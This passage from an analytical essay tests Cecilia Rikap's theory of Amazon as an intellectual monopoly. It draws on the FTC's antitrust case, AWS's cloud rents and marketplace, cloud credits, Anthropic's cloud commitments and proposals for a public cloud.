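The weakest step in the argument is the claim that carriers raise prices for everyone else. If a carrier could have earned more by charging small sellers $11, it had reason to do so before Amazon asked for a discount. The claim is plausible if the carrier has large fixed costs and would make a loss without the increase, or if small sellers lose so much trade to Amazon that they no longer qualify for their own discounts. Rikap gives no delivery prices over time that would show either. Without the price rise, the seller in the example still saves $4, so it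 gains from Amazon's discount.

The carriers were also less dependent on Amazon than the example implies. FedEx ended its US delivery contracts with Amazon in 2019, and UPS announced in January 2025 that it would cut the volume it carried for Amazon by more than half. UPS said Amazon was its largest customer but not its most profitable, which does suggest that Amazon had negotiated very low prices.

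Regulators have since concentrated on the pressure on sellers to use Amazon's fulfilment service. The FTC's 2023 complaint alleges that Amazon coerces sellers into using it, mainly through Prime, its subscription with fast delivery. Sellers need the Prime label to reach many of Amazon's best customers. Italy's competition authority had already ruled in December 2021 that Amazon abused its dominant position by reserving benefits such as the Prime label for sellers who used the service. It fined Amazon €1.13 billion, which it later reduced after a court ruling.

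This supports Rikap's conclusion more strongly than her own example does. A seller may choose Amazon's warehouses because they are cheaper, but it has much less choice if using another company's warehouses means losing the Prime label.

### Low prices and high prices

The FTC's 2023 lawsuit, which 18 states and Puerto Rico have joined, also challenges Amazon's rules on prices. The FTC alleges that Amazon has two monopolies, one in online superstores for shoppers and one in marketplace services for sellers, and that it protects them by punishing discounts elsewhere. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claims that until 2019 Amazon's contracts banned sellers from charging less on other sites, and that since 2015 Amazon has removed offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere. The plaintiffs put the cost to American shoppers at more than $11 billion a year.

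Amazon answers that its pricing rules protect customers' trust. In a 2023 statement quoted in Justia's *FTC and 17 States File Antitrust Lawsuit Against Amazon*, it argued that sellers have other options and that it is only part of a large retail market. Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed in 2024 and dismissed some of the states' claims. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true without deciding whether they are. In December 2025 Chun set the trial for March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Amazon and the FTC argued in October 2026 over whether the trial could start on that date, but the date had not changed as of November 30.

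Rulings in related cases have gone both ways. California accuses Amazon of making merchants agree not to sell for less elsewhere. In August 2026 a state judge refused to block the alleged practice before trial because the state had not shown that it was still going on, according to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*. Riley (2026) reports in *Amazon Can't Nix MIT Economist Input On Antitrust Case* that the judge in a private lawsuit in Seattle admitted evidence from an MIT economist who concluded from a model that Amazon's policies raised prices on other marketplaces. The judge accepted the method as sound enough to present in court, which is a much lower standard than accepting the result.

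Rikap says that sellers and workers pay for Amazon's low prices, whereas the FTC says that Amazon's rules keep prices high. They can both be right if "low" means lower than in other shops and "high" means higher than without the rules. Suppose a seller needs $10 after fees for each item. Amazon charges $10 in fees, so the seller prices the item at $20. Another marketplace charges $4, so the seller could price it at $14 there. But the seller would then lose the Buy Box on Amazon, so it sets the price at $20 on both sites. Amazon can truthfully say that nobody sells the item for less, although shoppers would pay $6 less on the other site without the rule. The other marketplace also loses its best way to draw shoppers from Amazon.

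The two accounts still differ on who bears the cost. If Amazon raises a fee by $1 and the seller raises its price by 60 cents, the shopper pays 60 cents and the seller 40 cents. The larger the share the FTC can show that shoppers pay, the smaller the share left for sellers and workers, who bear the cost in Rikap's account. Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents* quotes FTC evidence in which an Amazon executive expected sellers to pass their extra advertising costs on to customers.

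The FTC also alleges that Amazon raised its own retail prices with an algorithm called Project Nessie, which identified products where other shops would follow an increase. The alleged extra profit was more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, according to Courthouse News. Amazon said that the project was meant to stop price-matching from driving prices to unsustainable levels, and that the company had abandoned it years earlier. If the FTC proves its case, Rikap's claim that Amazon takes value from others would gain support, but her explanation of how Amazon escaped scrutiny would need changing. She argues that US authorities tolerated Amazon's power because shoppers benefited from low prices, whereas the FTC alleges that Amazon inflated some of those prices.

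### Monopoly capital or fiercer competition

Andrea Coveri, Claudio Cozza and Dario Guarascio (2022), in *Monopoly capital in the time of digital platforms*, analyse Amazon in the tradition of the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. Baran and Sweezy argued in 1966 that giant corporations avoid price wars with one another, compete through advertising and lower costs, and accumulate a growing surplus. An essay from the Socialist Project, a Canadian left-wing organisation, instead treats Amazon's rise as a sign of fiercer competition. Some Marxist economists define competition as the movement of capital towards higher profits, and by that definition a few giants can compete harder than many small firms.

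Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of competition is being described. The FTC counted over 560,000 active sellers on Amazon's US marketplace in early 2021, and a seller with that many rivals has little power over its price. Amazon also competes for shoppers with Walmart and others, which helps explain its heavy investment and thin margins in the 2010s. But it seems to face much weaker competition for sellers' business. Its advertising sales rose 22% in 2025, to $68.6 billion, although not all of that came from marketplace sellers.

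One way to decide between the two readings is to see what happens after Amazon raises its fees. If sellers move to cheaper marketplaces and shoppers follow them, competition limits what Amazon can charge. But if Amazon's pricing rules prevent those marketplaces from offering lower prices, as the FTC alleges, its fees can stay high even with several large rivals.

The monopoly reading would not by itself confirm Rikap's theory. She distinguishes intellectual monopolies from the corporations that Baran and Sweezy described, whose advantage came from the size of their physical capital. Yet Amazon won its carrier discounts by shipping so many parcels, and it can charge high fees because so many shoppers visit its site. Knowledge and data helped to build Amazon's scale, but an older kind of monopoly could use that scale in the same way. Only Amazon's use of sellers' sales data and its alleged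 manipulation of advertising auctions depend directly on information that others cannot see.

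## Amazon Web Services and artificial intelligence

Companies that run on Amazon Web Services (AWS) depend on Amazon for computers and software, much as merchants on its marketplace depend on it to reach shoppers. Rikap gives AWS only a few sentences in her 2020 article. She calls it "indispensable infrastructure" for customers such as General Electric, McDonald's and Netflix, and argues that it also lets Amazon see which young companies are growing. A start-up that suddenly rents much more computing power is probably winning customers, and Amazon can then invest in it, buy it or copy its product.

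The idea that AWS bills help Amazon choose start-ups to invest in or buy is plausible, since the bills show when a customer's computing use grows, but the evidence is thin. Rikap cites a 2011 press report on four start-ups that had received seed money from Amazon, and says that Amazon could eventually acquire them. Other companies had bought at least two of them before her article appeared. AppNexus, an advertising technology company, bought Yieldex in 2015, and the security company Barracuda Networks bought Sonian in 2017. Her example of a firm that Amazon forced to sell is Quidsi, the online nappy seller, but Quidsi's prices were public, so Amazon could have put pressure on it without AWS data. A better test would compare Amazon's investments with those of venture capital firms that cannot see AWS bills. If Amazon's investments followed jumps in computing use more closely, the bills had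 probably guided them.

### Renting machines and renting software

In her 2024 report for Common Wealth, which covers the cloud much more fully, Rikap distinguishes two kinds of rent. Amazon earns infrastructure rent by leasing machines, much as a landowner leases land, and intellectual rent on software, AI models and data whose code or contents it keeps secret. For example, a hospital might pay AWS $70 a month for machines and $30 for software that reads scans. If the machines cost Amazon $60, including a normal return on its investment, the infrastructure rent is $10. If running the software for one more customer costs $1, the intellectual rent is the other $29, minus the hospital's share of what Amazon spent developing the software.

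The hospital's engineers also learn little from software they cannot open. Rikap gives the larger example of Siemens in Social Europe's *Enclosing the internet*. Siemens held more AI patents than any other European company and launched its own cloud platform, MindSphere, to analyse data from the machines it sells. A year later, AWS took over part of the platform's development. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had meanwhile entered Siemens's medical business, so Siemens was relying on potential rivals.

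Rikap adds that rented AI improves as it processes customers' data, which widens the provider's lead. This is true of only some services, such as transcription and image recognition, where AWS's terms let it use customers' data to improve the service unless the customer opts out. Amazon says it does not train models on what customers type into Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out large AI models.

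According to Common Wealth, the machines are the expensive part of the package, while software and data are cheaper and sometimes free. If so, much of the money comes from physical equipment, the kind of capital that older monopolies had. The three largest providers' capital spending on the cloud was only 9% to 12% of their cloud revenue in 2021, according to the report. But in February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, most of it for AWS, whose sales in 2025 were $129 billion. Amazon needs a large income from AWS just to earn an ordinary return on that investment, so AWS's revenue by itself is poor evidence of rent.

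### The AWS marketplace, credits and start-ups

AWS also runs a marketplace where other companies sell software and data. It had 6,783 registered partners in January 2023, and 2,374 companies offered only one service there. Common Wealth reports that Amazon sets rules for their prices, caps yearly increases, and takes one to three months to review a price change. These controls are good evidence for Rikap's central idea that Amazon plans part of the activity of firms it does not own.

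Rikap puts Amazon's cut at 30% of each transaction, but AWS's published fees are lower. Since January 2024, four months before the report came out, AWS has charged 3% on publicly listed software services and data, and between 1.5% and 3% on privately negotiated contracts. It charges 20% on software packages that customers install on machines they rent from AWS. Amazon probably earns more from the computing that the software uses than from the fee.

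Rikap also infers that most partners depend entirely on the large clouds for their income, because they sell only computing services. A count of listings cannot show this, since a small software firm can sell the same product on its own website or through Microsoft. The firm may still have to rent machines from one of the three providers to run it.

Cloud credits, which are vouchers for free computing, bring in new customers. Rikap compares them to venture capital that a start-up can spend only on AWS. They cost Amazon little, since it can copy its software almost for free and a small project uses a tiny part of its capacity. A start-up that builds its product on AWS services must rewrite code to leave. Amazon also gives credits to researchers. In 2018 it made 387 such grants to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard.

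Rikap describes cloud-based start-ups as "born as endless rent payers", but she acknowledges in her 2020 article that the cloud greatly reduces the venture capital they need. For example, a founder who rents servers for $2,000 a month pays Amazon for as long as the company lasts, but might never have started it if they had needed to buy $500,000 of equipment first.

The providers also invest cash. Common Wealth reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably accounts for more than half of the three companies' share. Part of this money returns to the investors when the start-ups pay them for computing.

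### Rival models on the same clouds

*Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, Rikap's June 2025 briefing in Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* series, argues that the American cloud companies benefit even from Chinese competition in AI. Her main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly offered it on their clouds, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

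Investment analysts reached a similar conclusion from standard economics. Morningstar's *DeepSeek’s R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models* treats models and cloud computing as complements, like printers and ink, so cheaper models increase demand for the cloud. Suppose a bank pays $50,000 for a million answers from a proprietary model, of which $20,000 covers cloud computing. If the bank switches to a free model of equal quality, it pays only for computing, and at the lower price it asks for three million answers. The cloud provider's income rises to $60,000, and the owner of the proprietary model gets nothing.

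The provider can also earn less than before. If the new model needs only a quarter of the computing per answer, three million answers bring in $15,000. The bank could also run the model elsewhere. Liao points out in *China AI System #4* that organisations hosting Chinese models themselves spread the work across regional, government and private data centres.

Share prices are mixed evidence of how much of the AI industry a company controls. In an interview with Noyon (2026), *Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance*, Rikap cites the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release as a sign that the chip designer controls only a narrow part of the industry. But Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* reports that shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company fell when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared, though its analyst thought the fall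 was misplaced. If a fall in share price shows this about Nvidia, the same reasoning should apply to the cloud companies.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Rikap's 2026 book, *The Rulers*, places Amazon, Google and Microsoft above all other intellectual monopolies. She explains why in Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), using two terms adapted from a theory of how states exploit their position in international networks. A chokepoint is control of one market that others cannot avoid. A panopticon is a position from which a company can monitor the information passing through a whole network and use it to plan what others do.

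According to Rikap, Nvidia has a chokepoint in advanced chips, and Unilever has a panopticon of sorts because it sells many brands in many markets. But she argues that only the three cloud companies combine several chokepoints with the widest panopticon in Western capitalism. Even Nvidia's chips, she says, end up in their data centres. She compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technology, where a company like Netflix rents thousands of ready-made pieces of software that it would not write itself.

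The market figures support the claim of a chokepoint better for Amazon, Microsoft and Google together than for Amazon alone. *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, a July 2026 review in Jacobin, gives the three about 65% of the world market and says that most customers who tried to do without them gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. AWS had a stable share of 32% to 34% when Rikap wrote for Common Wealth. The market research firm Synergy put it at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, with Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. The combined 33% for Microsoft and Google matches Common Wealth's figure for 2023, so the share AWS lost seems to have gone to companies outside the three.

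The panopticon claim is harder to establish. Rikap told Noyon that the providers learn a great deal from metadata, which are records of how customers use a service rather than the content they store. Amazon could see from such records that a bank has doubled its use of image recognition, but not what the bank is looking for. It could use that to decide which service to develop next or what to charge, but it would need much more information to plan the bank's business.

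Rikap says that Nvidia is investing in independent data centres so that it can rent out its chips without the three large clouds. She takes this as proof of how much the cloud matters. The investment also suggests that a company with enough money and chips can enter the cloud market.

### Anthropic as customer, supplier and investment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a good test of Rikap's theory because Amazon invests in it, rents computers to it, sells its models and competes with it. Anthropic detailed these ties in the prospectus for its initial public offering, published in October 2026.

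Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is six times the $18 billion Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion in cloud commitments across all suppliers, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the amounts for the first three, which leaves about $114 billion for SpaceXAI.

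| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Share of $475bn |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | 26% |
| SpaceXAI | about $114bn | 24% |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | 9% |
| Others | about $85bn | 18% |

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity, while many of its own customers can leave at short notice. This fits Rikap's view that leading companies pass risk down to the firms that depend on them. But fixed commitments also helped Anthropic when demand grew. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell relative to revenue, from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later, when half-year revenue reached $16.3 billion. Amazon also takes a risk, because it would lose a large customer and much of its investment if Anthropic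 failed.

The figures on who captures the value are less favourable to Rikap's argument. Kahn's breakdown puts computing costs higher than Zinner's does, at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, or 74% of revenue together. But four-fifths of that money went into developing models that Anthropic owns. According to Fortune (2026), investors most recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the magazine expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners from the company's share sale. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. The firm's later *Adding it Up* (2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion, so estimates of Amazon's total gain are uncertain. Both companies have clearly done well, so their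 relationship is hard to describe as zero-sum.

Amazon also has little formal control over Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes and that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares. Rikap would reply that control does not require ownership. The best evidence for her view is Anthropic's growing reliance on cloud companies to sell its models. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these cloud companies are also its competitors, as *Newsletter No 26* (Critical Takes, 2026) points out. If Amazon used its position to favour its own models or dictate Anthropic's research, the relationship would come much closer to predation.

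Rikap concedes in a footnote to the Common Wealth report that buying from several clouds gives a customer more bargaining power, but she says the extra expense cancels the savings from using the cloud. Anthropic can afford that expense, while small start-ups have no comparable option. Amazon accounts for less than a quarter of Anthropic's cloud commitments, though the three rulers together account for 58%. Anthropic has committed slightly more to SpaceXAI, which Rikap does not count among the three, than to Amazon. This weakens her claim about the three companies more than Anthropic's choice among them does.

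In 2024 Rikap called OpenAI a satellite of Microsoft, whose cloud trained and ran its models. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the company. OpenAI thus became less dependent on Microsoft by turning to another of the companies Rikap calls rulers. Amazon now has a stake in two leading rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells its own Nova models, so it can profit whichever of them succeeds. It also designs its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, partly through its work with Anthropic. Catenaa reports that the chips are meant to reduce dependence on Nvidia, whose control over the supply of AI chips also affects Amazon.

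### Competition inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It identified fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between providers as obstacles to switching. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose special rules on them.

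In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's cloud should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. It aimed to finish in about twelve months. Rikap had complained in Social Europe that the law hardly mentioned the cloud. The law does list cloud computing among the services it covers, but its automatic thresholds are partly based on user numbers, a measure that suits social networks better than business clouds. Tech Policy Press argues that the law will not work in this market unless the Commission names cloud providers as gatekeepers.

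From January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers. This should make leaving AWS cheaper, but a customer that has built its product on AWS's own software will still have to rewrite the product.

### Rikap's public cloud

Rikap thinks that such measures can limit the rents without removing their causes. Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a favourable review of *The Rulers*, summarises her reasons. Competition law usually examines one market at a time and looks for control through ownership, whereas the cloud companies operate across industries and control firms they do not own.

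Rikap proposes a public cloud run by an autonomous international body, starting with services for healthcare and funded by a tax on the profits of intellectual monopolies. Public institutions would cut their ties with the large cloud providers, and a new international research institution would develop advanced technology under democratic control. In her Common Wealth report, she argues that countries should pool their efforts because OpenAI credited 276 employees in its report on GPT-4, more people than a university or start-up could easily assemble. The new institution would need enough computing power, access to public datasets, and salaries that could attract researchers back from technology companies.

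The most obvious objection to the public cloud is its cost. A 10% tax on Amazon's 2025 net income of $77.7 billion would have raised $7.8 billion, about 4% of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. Taxing Microsoft and Google too would raise more, but governments would have to agree on how to collect and share the money, and the United States would have little reason to help. Tax revenue would also shrink if the public cloud reduced the monopolies' rents. A service limited to hospitals would cost much less than a rival to AWS, though it would probably still need chips from Nvidia.

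The AI Now Institute's *A Public-Interest Digital Industrial Strategy* describes Gaia-X, a European project to build a network of independent cloud services, as having had limited success. European providers' share of their own market has fallen to around 13%, according to Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026). Rikap wrote in *Social Europe* that the region would probably never catch up, although she thought it should try.

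Other critics of the cloud companies think governments should use the powers they already have. The Financial Times opinion article *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three* recommends utility regulation, competition policy and public purchasing, including a duty to offer fair access. Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, in *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice*, favour making it easier for customers to use several providers. These measures would be quicker and cheaper than building a public cloud, but they would leave most of the infrastructure privately owned. The Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* argues that support for local clouds will fail unless governments also tackle the dominance of the existing providers. On that view, Rikap's public cloud would need the competition law she considers inadequate, because hospitals could not easily move to it while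 leaving AWS was expensive.
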